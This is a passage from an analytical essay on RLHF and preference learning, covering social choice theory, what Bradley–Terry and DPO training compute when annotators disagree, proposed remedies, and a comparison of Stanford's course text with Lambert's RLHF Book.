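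If people may decide for themselves what they read, Prude's choice ranks "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it", and Lewd's choice ranks "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". But both prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so each of the three outcomes loses to another. Sen's theorem is that no rule can handle every combination of preferences, respect unanimity, and give each of at least two people the final say over one pair of alternatives. The proof doesn't use Arrow's independence condition.

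Mishra concludes that RLHF can't respect the private ethical preferences of more than one annotator. This is too strong, because the conflict arises only for some combinations of preferences. Mishra's own example, about three statements on a political party, isn't one of them. One annotator ranks the statements 3, 1, 2 and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1. Choosing statement 2 is consistent with unanimity and with both of the individual choices Mishra wants to protect.

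The paradox depends on what Stanford calls nosy preferences, which are preferences about what happens to other people. If Prude and Lewd each cared only about their own reading, both could have their way. A chatbot can likewise give different users different fiction, but personalisation won't satisfy someone who wants nobody to read violent stories. Some nosy preferences still deserve weight, such as not wanting strangers to get bomb-making instructions. Developers have to decide which ones count, and ordinary preference data is little help. An annotator who rejects a violent story may dislike reading it or may want to keep it from everyone, and the recorded choice is the same either way. Asking "Would you want this for yourself?" and "Should other adults be able to get this?" separately would help distinguish the two.

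### A programme for using social choice

Conitzer and colleagues' paper came out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023, and its 12 authors include Lambert. They argue that developers should use social choice theory to decide whom to ask, what kind of feedback to collect and how to combine it. They propose several ways to add an explicit voting rule to training:

- Several annotators rank the same answers, a voting rule combines their rankings, and the developer trains the reward model on the result.
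- A model learns to predict each person's ratings from their characteristics. The developer simulates ratings from a representative population and combines them into a reward.
- The simulated population elects one answer to each prompt, and the language model learns to imitate the winners. Alternatively, it could hold the election each time a user asks a question.

A rule could also elect several answers, which the chatbot would present as a list of typical views. For some questions, Conitzer and colleagues suggest building separate systems for different groups, though they warn that this could divide people unnecessarily or produce systems with conflicting goals.

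The main advantage is that people outside the company could see the voting rule and argue about it, but the theory doesn't determine which rule the developer should use. The 23-voter example comes from the same paper. Simulated voters are riskier than real ones. Lerner and colleagues found that models trained on one group's answers usually weren't the best at predicting that group, so a simulated election could misrepresent the minorities it was meant to include. Real panels avoid this problem, but a panel of five needs five times as many rankings for the same prompts.

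Voting theory also usually assumes a short list of alternatives. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that developers are choosing between settings of a model's many parameters. It proposes comparing models by their impact instead, so that existing results on voting can apply. Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward model with good voting properties may still produce a policy without them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some newer alternatives to pooled rewards as not yet settled practice.

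A developer could test inexpensively whether the choice of voting rule matters for a particular product. Five annotators could rank the same four answers to each of a few hundred prompts, and the developer could count how often Borda's rule, instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs pick different winners. If they rarely do, the choice between these rules is not worth spending much money on. If they often pick different winners on medical or political questions, the developer would have reason to recruit a larger panel for those prompts.

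## What standard preference training computes when people disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if a developer fits a reward model to pooled comparisons, with a single Bradley–Terry utility for each alternative, the utilities rank the alternatives by Borda score, or average win rate.

The theorem covers disagreement between people and, more generally, any hidden context, meaning anything that influences a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model. Hidden context usually includes the annotator's identity and mood and, in some datasets, whether the instructions asked for the more helpful or the less harmful answer.

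### Why the fit follows average win rates

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The developer has unlimited comparisons, and so knows p(a, b), the share of judgments that favour a over b, exactly.
- Every pair of alternatives is equally common in the data.
- Each alternative can have any utility. A neural network has less freedom, because it has to calculate its scores from the text.

It does not assume that the Bradley–Terry formula describes anyone's choices. The proof starts from a property of the best fit: for each alternative, the predicted number of wins equals the actual number. If s(a) is the fitted utility of a, then for every a

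Σ σ(s(a) − s(b)) = Σ p(a, b),

where both sums run over all alternatives b, and a comparison of a with itself counts as half a win on each side. The right-hand side rises with a's Borda score. The left-hand side is G(s(a)), where G(t) = Σ σ(t − s(b)). G is the same increasing function for every alternative, so a higher Borda score always means a higher fitted utility. A penalty on large utilities adds another increasing term and leaves the ranking unchanged.

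This is harmless if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every alternative, because Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking then matches the ranking by average utility. It can do damage when an answer matters much more to some people than to others. Their example is a chatbot that advises on college applications and whose customers mostly come from well-off families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for students with low incomes, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. The majority save a little time, but a poorer student could lose a place at college as a result.

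### A majority winner that comes second

Suppose 55% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and 45% rank them B, C, A. A gets 55% of the vote against each of the others, so its average win rate is 55%. B gets 45% against A and 100% against C, an average of 72.5%, and C averages 22.5%. B has the highest average win rate, or Borda score, although a majority prefers A.

With A's utility set to 0, the best-fitting utilities are about 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. They predict that B beats A 63% of the time and C 82% of the time. These predictions add up to 145%, as do the true figures of 45% and 100%. The model can't match all three pairs, and fitting B's 100% win rate over C raises B's utility so far that the model predicts the wrong winner between A and B.

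B may still be the better answer. If first, second and third place are worth 2, 1 and 0 points of utility to everyone, B averages 1.45 and A only 1.10. But if the 55% value A at 10 instead of 2, A averages 5.5, even though the comparisons are the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use an even simpler example to prove that no method can always recover average utility from such data. Suppose people always pick the answer they value more, and everyone values A at 0. In one population, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, so B's average is 1. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so its average is −1. People choose B half the time in both populations, so any method that uses only their choices must give the same estimate for both and be wrong about at least one.

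The Borda winner can also be wrong by both average utility and majority vote. In another of their examples, the answer with the highest average utility beats every other answer in a head-to-head majority vote but comes second in the Borda count.

### DPO keeps the order but not the proportions

Stanford's *Aggregation* chapter applies the result to DPO. According to its theorem, DPO multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to the response's Borda score. Responses with higher Borda scores do get larger factors, but the factors are not proportional to the scores.

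DPO gives each response y the score s(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. Suppose the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently from a distribution D. At the minimum of the average DPO loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, so

Σ D(y′) σ(s(y) − s(y′)) = Σ D(y′) p(y, y′).

The right-hand side is a Borda score that gives more weight to rivals the developer draws more often. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, derive this condition and conclude only that DPO's scores have the same order as the Borda scores. As before, the left-hand side is one increasing function G of s(y). Solving for the policy gives

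π(y)/π_ref(y) = exp(G⁻¹(weighted Borda score of y)/β).

The factors are not, in general, proportional to the Borda scores, because halving β squares the ratio between two responses' factors but leaves their Borda scores unchanged. The table shows the effect for the 55/45 example when the reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 0.55 | 0.725 | 0.225 |
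| Fitted utility | 0 | 0.53 | −0.99 |
| Policy if proportional to Borda score | 37% | 48% | 15% |
| DPO policy, β = 1 | 33% | 55% | 12% |
| DPO policy, β = 0.1 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0% |

B's Borda score is 1.3 times A's. A model trained with DPO gives B 1.7 times as often as A when β is 1, and about 200 times as often when β is 0.1. A student who believed the proportional version would expect the chatbot to give A more than a third of the time, but at a typical β it almost never gives A, the majority's favourite.

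Proportionality holds in one special case, when there are only two responses and β is 1. A response that wins 73% of comparisons then gets 73% of the probability. When β is 0.1, the same win rate gives that response odds of about 22,000 to 1.

Stanford's proof sketch has two slips. It averages the left-hand side of the condition over the trained policy's probability ratios instead of D, and it inverts one fraction in the loss, which makes people's choices cancel out. The sketch also stops at the condition without deriving the proportional formula. The chapter's code demonstration checks only the correct claim, that the two rankings match. One of the chapter's learning outcomes incorrectly describes DPO as maximising the expected Borda score, but a policy that did so would always give B.

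### How the choice of pairs can change the winner

Stanford warns that the match with Borda scores may fail in practice because developers may collect some kinds of response more than others, different annotators may judge different pairs, or the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong.

Uneven collection can change the winner in the 55/45 example. B does 45 percentage points better than A against C, while A does five points better than B against either A or B (counting a tie as half). If C makes up a share q of the responses, B's weighted Borda score minus A's is therefore

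0.45q − 0.05(1 − q) = 0.5q − 0.05.

B wins only if C makes up more than 10% of the responses. The choice between A and B therefore depends on how often the starting model writes C, even though nobody ranks C first. The result could reverse during training. With β at 0.1, the trained policy almost never writes C, so a new round of comparisons between its own responses would put A ahead.

The choice of annotators matters just as much. If only people from the larger group judged A against B, A's average win rate would rise to 0.775 and B's would fall to 0.5, even though everyone's preferences stayed the same.

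Stanford's last warning, that DPO no longer corresponds to any clean voting rule if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, is partly mistaken. The condition above holds for any set of win rates, including those in the 55/45 example, which the model can't represent. The Borda result is mainly useful in such cases, because if the model were right, majority voting and Borda's rule would give the same ranking. Dependent sampling is a more serious problem, as when a developer always pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's. Each response is then compared with a different mix of alternatives, so G is no longer the same for all responses and the ranking need not follow any Borda score.

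Shirali and colleagues looked for this sensitivity in responses to 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others valued each possible answer, then calculated Borda scores under different sampling distributions. Changing the distribution could alter the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136 (9%). In half of the sensitive cases, moving less than 23% of the probability away from equal sampling was enough. The comparisons were inferred from the estimated values, since respondents never chose between pairs of answers. The study also had only three groups, so it might miss disagreement within them.

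### Which voting axioms the fit satisfies

*Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, by Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, predates the Borda result and examines whether maximum-likelihood fitting satisfies conditions from voting theory. One motivation was a project in which online workers compared pairs of kidney patients, and researchers pooled the answers into a single Bradley–Terry model to help decide who should receive a transplant.

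Two conditions hold for Bradley–Terry and for Thurstone's model:

- Pareto efficiency: if A beats B more often than it loses, and also has more wins and fewer losses than B against every other alternative, then A's fitted utility is at least as high as B's.
- Monotonicity: an extra judgment in favour of A over B never lowers A, or raises B, relative to any other alternative.

Two others fail. The fit can contradict a consistent set of majorities, as in the 55/45 example. Noothigattu and colleagues sampled win rates for three alternatives evenly, kept only the cases where the majorities formed a ranking, and found that Bradley–Terry contradicted that ranking 16.6% of the time. The fit can also rank A above C in each of two datasets but C above A when the two are combined. For Thurstone's model, this happened in about 1.5% of pairs of datasets. Real preferences aren't spread evenly, so neither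 figure can be used to predict how often a company would run into the problem.

Noothigattu and colleagues regard these failures as sensible behaviour in many cases, since the fitted ranking goes against a narrow majority in order to match an overwhelming one. Their reassuring results assume that every alternative can have its own utility, which makes them harder to apply to language models. Suppose a reward model can score an answer only by multiplying its length by a constant, and everyone prefers 300 words to both 200 and 2,000. With equal numbers of both comparisons, the best constant is negative, because 300 is much further from 2,000 than from 200. The model then ranks 200 words above 300, against a unanimous preference. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Luise Ge and colleagues proved that fitting can violate unanimity even when each person's utility is a weighted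 sum of the same features the reward model uses.

### How much utility can a method lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures a method's worst-case loss by its distortion. This is the average utility of the best available policy divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the population that makes this ratio largest. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each user prefers A to B with probability σ(k(u(A) − u(B))). The constant k describes how reliably people pick what they value more. When k is 5, someone whose utilities for two answers differ by 1, the largest possible gap, picks the one they value more 99.3% of the time.

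Some loss is unavoidable because the logistic curve flattens out. Suppose 20% of users value A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With k at 5, the minority almost always picks A, and the majority picks it 38% of the time because the gap is so small. A therefore wins about 50% of its comparisons with each rival, and every other pair also splits 50-50. A's average utility is 0.2, compared with 0.08 for every other answer, but no method can identify A from one comparison per user.

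Gölz and colleagues prove that, with many alternatives and one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e^−k)/(1 − e^−k),

which is about 2.5 when k is 5. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats more than half the time, achieves this limit exactly. RLHF and DPO can do worse. With no limit on how far the policy may move from the reference policy, their distortion is at most the square of that figure, or 6.4 when k is 5. With a limit, it can grow exponentially with k. If the developer pairs responses in a dependent way, it can be arbitrarily large even for a fixed k.

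The exponential case requires an unusual dataset in which most comparisons include one excellent answer that the reference policy almost never writes. The trained policy then has to choose between two other answers, which the fit ranks badly because people rarely compared them directly. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can get when the comparisons come from the reference policy itself, which is closer to how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. The theorem is therefore a good reason to check comparisons of another model's responses before reusing them, but weaker evidence against RLHF in general.

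Nash learning requires developers to solve a game between policies instead of maximising a score. Its guarantee also concerns only the worst-case population. In the 55/45 example, unrestricted Nash learning always gives A, which is the worse answer if adjacent places in a ranking are equally far apart.

### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible utilities. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation d, and predicts

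P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(d(A)² + d(B)²)).

Another version gives each answer a probability distribution over ten fixed utility levels. A wide distribution is a warning sign for the developer that something hidden affects how people judge the answer.

The first version can fit the 55/45 example almost perfectly. It gives A a slightly higher mean than B and a much larger spread, and it puts C just below B, with almost no spread for B or C. The large spread shows that people disagree about A, but the developer still has to decide how to handle that disagreement. Picking the highest mean selects A, while picking the answer whose bad outcome is least bad selects B.

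In a simulation, answers were numbered from 0 to 1. An answer below 0.8 had a utility equal to its number for everyone, while an answer above 0.8 had a utility of either twice its number or zero, with equal probability. The answer at 1 had the highest average utility, but its average win rate was only 0.55, compared with about 0.9 for answers just below 0.8. The scores from ordinary fitting closely followed the win rates, while the new method correctly showed a wide spread of utilities for answers above 0.8.

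The researchers then trained reward models from the language model Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. Annotators had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but the type of prompt usually revealed which standard they had used. To hide the standard, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite one. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The cautious versions in the table score each answer by the bottom 1% of its range.

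| Reward model | Labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

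The cautious ten-level model preferred the harmful answer about half as often as the ordinary model, but was two points less accurate. The improvement came entirely from the caution, since without it both new models did worse than the ordinary one. The method also detected the mixture of standards. In the mean-and-spread model, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in utility with helpfulness labels alone and 77% with harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% with both together.

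This is encouraging evidence for safety filters, but limited evidence about people with different tastes. The hidden context was the labelling standard. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time when it used the same standard, and the researchers tested reward models without training a chatbot on them. A drawback of caution is that it lowers the score of anything people disagree about, including an unusual story that half the readers love.

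### Sharing out the probability

Another remedy is to let the policy reflect the division of opinion. In *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this without knowing who gave which answer. They find each response's lowest win rate against any other response. The share of people who rank the response first can't exceed this rate, because those people would choose it in every comparison. The policy then gives each response a probability proportional to this rate.

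In the 55/45 example, the worst win rates are 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0 for C, so the policy gives A 55% of the time and B 45%, exactly matching people's first choices. With more than two serious contenders, the match is only approximate, because different populations can produce the same pairwise data. The method satisfies Pareto efficiency and monotonicity. However, Kim and colleagues prove that no method can both guarantee every group a proportional share and always pick an alternative that wins every majority contest. The developer can adjust a setting to move gradually from the first goal to the second.

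In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional policy beat a random choice of film 59.9% of the time, compared with 77.8% for RLHF. The lowest ratio of a film's probability to its share of first choices was 0.49 under the proportional policy and 0 under RLHF. The proportional policy was also harder to manipulate. With the setting at 1, a group that misreported its ranking raised its favourite's probability by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, compared with 5.5 points under RLHF.

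The advantage mostly disappeared with a language model. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B on comparisons from another model that simulated two groups of users. On the same proportionality measure, their method scored 0.54 to DPO's 0.52 when the groups differed in expertise, and both methods scored 0.14 when the groups differed in how much information they wanted. When the groups differed in style, DPO scored higher, 0.80 to 0.75. Their method also takes more computation than DPO because it trains two models in turn. Like a random dictatorship, it can give dangerous answers, so a developer would need a separate safety rule.

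### Finding out who answered

The other remedies collect more information. Shirali and colleagues aim for the policy that maximises average utility across types of user, with the usual KL penalty. Comparisons reveal only differences in utility within each type, so each type's zero point is arbitrary. They argue that a weighted average is therefore the only way to combine utilities without making the ranking depend on those zero points. This rules out, for example, maximising the utility of the worst-off type. They add that the choice of weights is a social question.

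Their least demanding method uses two judgments from each person to estimate how much people's utility gaps vary, then corrects the probability in the DPO loss accordingly. It requires an extra model to predict pairs of judgments, and the correction is only approximate. In a simulation with 40 possible responses and three types of user, DPO favoured a compromise, while the corrected version rightly favoured the two responses with the highest average utility.

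A more demanding method asks someone of every type to judge each pair and keeps only the unanimous verdicts. Suppose one type's utility gap in favour of A is 2 and another's is −1. The odds that both pick A rather than both pick B are e² · e^−1 = e^1. The log of these odds is the sum of the gaps, and dividing it by two gives the average. These two types would agree only 32% of the time, so the method discards most of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any DPO-style loss that reliably finds the best policy has to discard every disagreement.

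They tested this method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Agreement with the true average utility rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. But they kept drawing simulated judgments for each pair until all three types agreed, and the comparison doesn't count the discarded labels. With real annotators, it would probably be cheaper to train a reward model for each type, average their scores, relabel the data and run ordinary DPO. Shirali and colleagues also suggest this, although it requires training and storing several models and knowing each annotator's type.

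Some methods address differences in how strongly people feel. *The Sign Estimator* argues that standard fitting gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) let the strength of preference vary across the training data, which requires learning its distribution. They tested the method on three datasets with two language models and report a gain of 11.2 points on Pythia-2.8B, with the largest gains where strength varied most. Varying strength alone can't represent people who want opposite things.

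Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that comparisons of three responses can identify a mixture of preferences, but two-way comparisons can't. For example, suppose half the people in one population rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. In another population, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Both populations split 50–50 on every pair. But when people choose a favourite from all three, nobody in the first population picks B and nobody in the second picks A.

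Their method uses the EM algorithm to train a policy for each type, then combines the policies to limit the worst-off type's loss. Shirali and colleagues object that this procedure is complicated and isn't guaranteed to find the right types. Three-way questions also take annotators longer.

Even a perfect record of choices doesn't fully explain why people disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that a split may reflect lasting differences between people, indifference hidden by a forced choice, or both. A "no preference" button would help separate the two causes and would be very easy to add.

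## How industry guides treat the same ideas

Lambert's RLHF Book, the fullest industry guide, devotes much of its space to practical questions, such as whether annotators should have a "no preference" option. Lambert notes that Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) lets people declare a tie, while Anthropic's early annotators had to use an eight-point scale with no midpoint. Industry guides lean toward practice and university courses toward theory, but they overlap. Lambert's book derives DPO more fully than some Stanford lectures do and has a chapter on the philosophy of preferences, while Stanford's text includes Python code and an optional section on reinforcement learning.

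### A book organised around training

Lambert's RLHF Book has 17 chapters and two appendices. After three introductory chapters, six cover the stages and methods of training: imitation, reward models, reinforcement learning, reasoning, DPO and related methods, and rejection sampling. The next four cover data and preferences, and the last four practical matters such as evaluation. Stanford's text starts with how people choose, a subject Lambert's book reaches in its tenth chapter, when readers may already have trained a reward model and a policy.

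Lambert started the book in May 2024 and rearranged the free web version in January 2026 to match the print edition from Manning, a technical publisher. In the preface on Manning's site, Lambert recalls being shocked by how little public information there was about training such models, including basic definitions of common algorithms. This shortage helps explain why the book covers how companies buy preference data, which a newcomer would have struggled to learn about elsewhere, whereas Luce's axiom has been in libraries since 1959.

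A lecture course followed in March 2026. One of the eleven sessions in its outline covers the chapters on the nature of preferences and on preference data.

### What Lambert proves and what readers run

Lambert assumes the Bradley–Terry formula, calling it a useful approximation, and derives the reward model's loss from it. For DPO, the book proves a step that Yang and Sharma only state in their lectures, which is the formula for the policy that maximises the RLHF objective. Lambert then works out how DPO changes the policy. For a chosen response A and a rejected response B, training moves the model's weights in the direction

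βw(∇log π(A|x) − ∇log π(B|x)), where w = σ(s(B) − s(A)).

Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest, and s is DPO's score for a response. Both scores are zero at the start of training, so w is 0.5. It rises to 0.88 if the model wrongly scores B higher by 2, and falls to 0.12 if the model scores A higher by 2. DPO therefore makes its largest changes for pairs the model still gets wrong.

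Lambert also derives the policy gradient, the basis of the reinforcement learning stage. The gradient of the average reward equals

E[r(y) ∇log π(y)],

so a developer can estimate it by sampling answers, scoring them and making high-scoring ones more likely. Subtracting a baseline from every score leaves the average unchanged but makes the estimate less noisy. One method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, uses the average score of the other answers to the same prompt as the baseline. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the adjusted scores are 0.37, −0.17, 0.10 and −0.30. Lambert proves that a variant of GRPO, a method popular for training reasoning models, gives the same adjusted scores multiplied by a constant (three-quarters for four answers).

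The book supplies code for these methods and suggests small experiments. The best one is on rejection sampling, which works as follows:

1. The model writes many answers to each prompt, often between 10 and 30.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The developer keeps the highest-scoring answers.
4. The model learns to imitate the answers the developer kept.

Readers train a model on the answers a reward model picks for school mathematics problems, then repeat the training with answers picked at random. If the reward model's picks don't produce a better model than the random ones, its scores aren't helping on those problems. Stanford's driving example doesn't include a comparison with random choices.

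The same chapter presents a selection method that conflicts with the theory. In Lambert's example, a reward model scores four answers to each of five prompts. Keeping the best answer to each prompt is consistent with the theory. The conflicting method keeps the five highest-scoring answers overall, which selects two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth.

A Bradley–Terry reward model gives no basis for comparing scores across prompts, because annotators compare only answers to the same prompt. Adding 0.3 to all four scores for the fifth prompt would fit the annotators' choices equally well, but the top five would then include two answers to that prompt and none to the first. A neural network may learn roughly comparable scores in practice, but the loss doesn't require it to. Lambert explains earlier in the book that only differences in score matter, but doesn't apply this to rejection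 sampling. Comparing scores across prompts would make sense with a model that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, because these probabilities mean the same thing for every prompt.

### Which topics each text covers

The table compares Stanford's text with the RLHF Book's first eleven chapters and the lecture on preferences. "Not in summaries" means the topic doesn't appear in the chapter summaries in Stanford's introduction.

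| Topic | Stanford | RLHF Book |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry formula | Follows from utility plus noise | Assumed; loss derived |
| Luce's independence condition | Central theme of *Foundations* | Absent |
| Mixed populations | Explained as a reason the condition fails | Mentioned |
| Fisher information, active selection | Several design criteria | Absent for preferences |
| Dueling bandits | Taught, with different kinds of winner | Absent |
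| Arrow's theorem | Taught, with ways round it | Named in the lecture, without its conditions |
| Borda score | Linked to DPO in a proof sketch | Absent |
| Behaviour versus preference | Examples and numerical exercises | Discussed without mathematics |
| Reward-model code | Python examples and a language-model case study | Full program |
| Policy gradients | Optional section on reinforcement learning | Derived and programmed |
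| Rejection sampling | Not in summaries | Own chapter |
| Annotation contracts and interfaces | Not in summaries | Own chapter |

Lambert leaves out most of the theory, as general university courses do, but teaches the idea behind active selection for problems whose answers a program can check. Many developers train only on problems the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time and writes 16 answers to it, all 16 will be wrong in 72% of cases, leaving the training algorithm no better answer to favour. If it solves the problem 20% of the time, all 16 will be wrong in only 3% of cases. The variance of the results is p(1 − p), the same expression as the Fisher information in one comparison. A reader who understands this filter already has the intuition needed for Stanford's *Elicitation* chapter.

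### Why Lambert says RLHF will never be solved

In the chapter on the nature of preferences, Lambert traces the idea of scoring choices from a French logic textbook of 1662 to modern control theory. Engineers minimise measurable costs, such as energy use. The concept of reward came from psychology, where it describes what strengthens an animal's behaviour. Human preferences are less stable than costs or rewards. Lambert argues in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that treating the three as interchangeable is the root cause of many biases in RLHF.

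The lecture's main target is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If a person's choices between gambles satisfy four axioms, the person acts as if maximising the average of some utility. The axioms are:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
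- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which one the person prefers.

This independence axiom differs from both Luce's condition and Arrow's. According to Lambert, RLHF relies on the theorem to justify a single reward score, but essentially none of the axioms hold for annotators. Their preferences change over time, depend on how the interface presents the answers, and can form cycles.

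The criticism applies more to training the policy than to fitting the reward model. Annotators choose between two pieces of text and never between gambles, so fitting a reward model doesn't require the theorem. It does require assumptions about noisy choices, such as Luce's condition, which the lecture leaves out.

The theorem matters when RLHF maximises average reward. Suppose one policy always gives an answer with a utility of 1, while another gives an answer worth 3 half the time and one worth 0 the other half. Ignoring the KL penalty, RLHF favours the second policy because its average is 1.5. A user with a medical question might well prefer the first. Comparisons between single answers can't settle which policy people would prefer, because they measure how often people prefer one answer to another but not how much risk people would accept.

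Lambert's treatment of voting theory is thin. The chapter says only that no technique can meet every fairness criterion, and the lecture lists Arrow's theorem among the limits of utility theory. But the theorem is about combining several people's rankings, so it would hold even if each person had a well-behaved utility function. Lambert also omits the theorem's four conditions, so students can't work out which one a reward model violates.

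Lambert covers the gap between behaviour and preference better, citing Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that choice and preference are different and Albert Hirschman's 1984 point that people have preferences about their own preferences. The pantry owner who keeps eating Doritos but wishes not to want them is an example of both.

Manning's *The Nature of Preferences*, an online overview of the print chapter, also warns that low agreement between annotators may reflect real differences in what they want, and that the number of options on screen can affect what people choose. The overview says that RLHF will never be fully "solved" but is still useful because developers apply it to more manageable problems of style and performance.

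This position is reasonable but not a proven result, and a developer can't use it to work out how much a particular product is losing. Theoretical work can sometimes quantify that loss. For example, Gölz and colleagues' distortion bound gives a minimum worst-case loss under stated assumptions. Those assumptions may not fit the product, but a developer can check whether they do.

### What it takes to buy preferences

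Lambert's chapter on preference data describes buying data from a vendor, which would be hard to reproduce in a classroom. A small contract costs about $500,000 and might run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The developer and the vendor first agree on detailed instructions for annotators. The early batches help them refine the task, and the developer expects to discard much of that data. By the fourth or fifth week, new data should visibly improve the model.

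Contracts with data vendors often run into problems. Vendors have too few annotators to meet demand, so they favour large or famous customers. According to Lambert, some vendors have delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. Standard terms often forbid the customer to release the data. Developers probably spend millions of dollars on data that they never use in a final model.

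A contract like this limits how much a developer can use the methods in Stanford's *Elicitation* chapter. Those methods often use each answer to choose the next question, but with six weekly deliveries, the developer can revise the choice of pairs only five times. Methods that choose questions in batches would suit the contract better. The instructions also need to be ready before the first delivery, when the developer knows least about where annotators will disagree.

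The chapter describes how interfaces differ but covers their effect on the mathematics in less detail. Midjourney, an image generator, shows users several pictures and records which one they select. Suppose half the users want a watercolour, a quarter want a photograph and a quarter want a cartoon. If the program shows two near-identical watercolours, a photograph and a cartoon, each picture gets 25% of the choices. A model that assumes Luce's independence condition then gives all four the same utility and predicts that a watercolour would beat the photograph 50% of the time. If users who want cartoons have no preference between the two, the watercolour would actually win 62.5% of the time. A developer can reduce this error by checking for near-copies before showing the pictures, but would need to know about Luce's condition to see why the check matters.

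Practitioners tend to settle modelling questions by trying things. Most annotation interfaces record how much better one answer is, but developers usually reduce this to a winner and a loser. When Meta trained Llama 2, it instead subtracted a margin m from the score gap:

−log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B) − m).

In Lambert's example, annotators rate A at 5 out of 5 and B at 2, so the margin m is 3. When the reward model scores A higher by 3, the ordinary loss is only 0.05, but the loss with the margin is 0.69, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the models grew. Stanford's course would examine what the margin assumes about ratings, such as whether the step from 2 to 3 means as much as the step from 4 to 5. Meta's experience shows that the answer may not matter much for average performance, but it doesn't show whether the margin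 treated harsh and generous raters fairly.

Lambert advises developers to collect comparisons of answers from the model they are training or a closely related one. The theory supports this, because the fitted utilities depend on which answers people compare. Yet two recent open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, did well with comparisons in which every chosen answer came from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and every rejected answer came from one with 0.6 billion.

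Pukdee and colleagues' result implies that a high score then means only that an answer is more typical of the large model than of the small one. This probably works well for general quality because the large model is better at most things. It wouldn't teach a model whether users want short or long answers, except by copying the large model's habits.

Outsiders can rarely check whether a trained model follows the instructions its annotators received. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT's annotators and later deleted them, though Lambert recovered a copy and hosts it online. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

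### Does the data matter more than the assumptions?

Practitioners have good evidence that engineering details can decide results. Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023, but it produced no clearly influential model until that autumn, when developers found that it needed a much lower learning rate (the size of each training step). They could not have derived this from the axioms of choice theory. Lambert also cites studies that compared algorithms on the same data and found DPO only slightly behind reinforcement learning. He concludes that the starting model and the data matter far more than which of DPO's many variants is used.

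Another of Lambert's examples is weaker evidence for the importance of data. The Allen Institute for AI raised its OLMoE model's average benchmark score from 35 to 48, mostly by changing the post-training. This shows that post-training matters, but not how much of the gain came from the data and how much from the method. In one exercise, readers can test the importance of data by holding the DPO loss fixed and changing the dataset.

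The academic reply is that average scores can hide who benefits. In the earlier example, 55% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. If every pair is equally common, the standard fit, which puts B first, correctly predicts 66.7% of individual choices, while a model that put A first would predict 70%. A developer who saw one of these figures on a dashboard would probably blame noisy annotators, and might not notice that the two models disagree about which answer to give everyone. Lambert's suggested checks for a DPO run, which include accuracy and the gap between scores, would have the same weakness.

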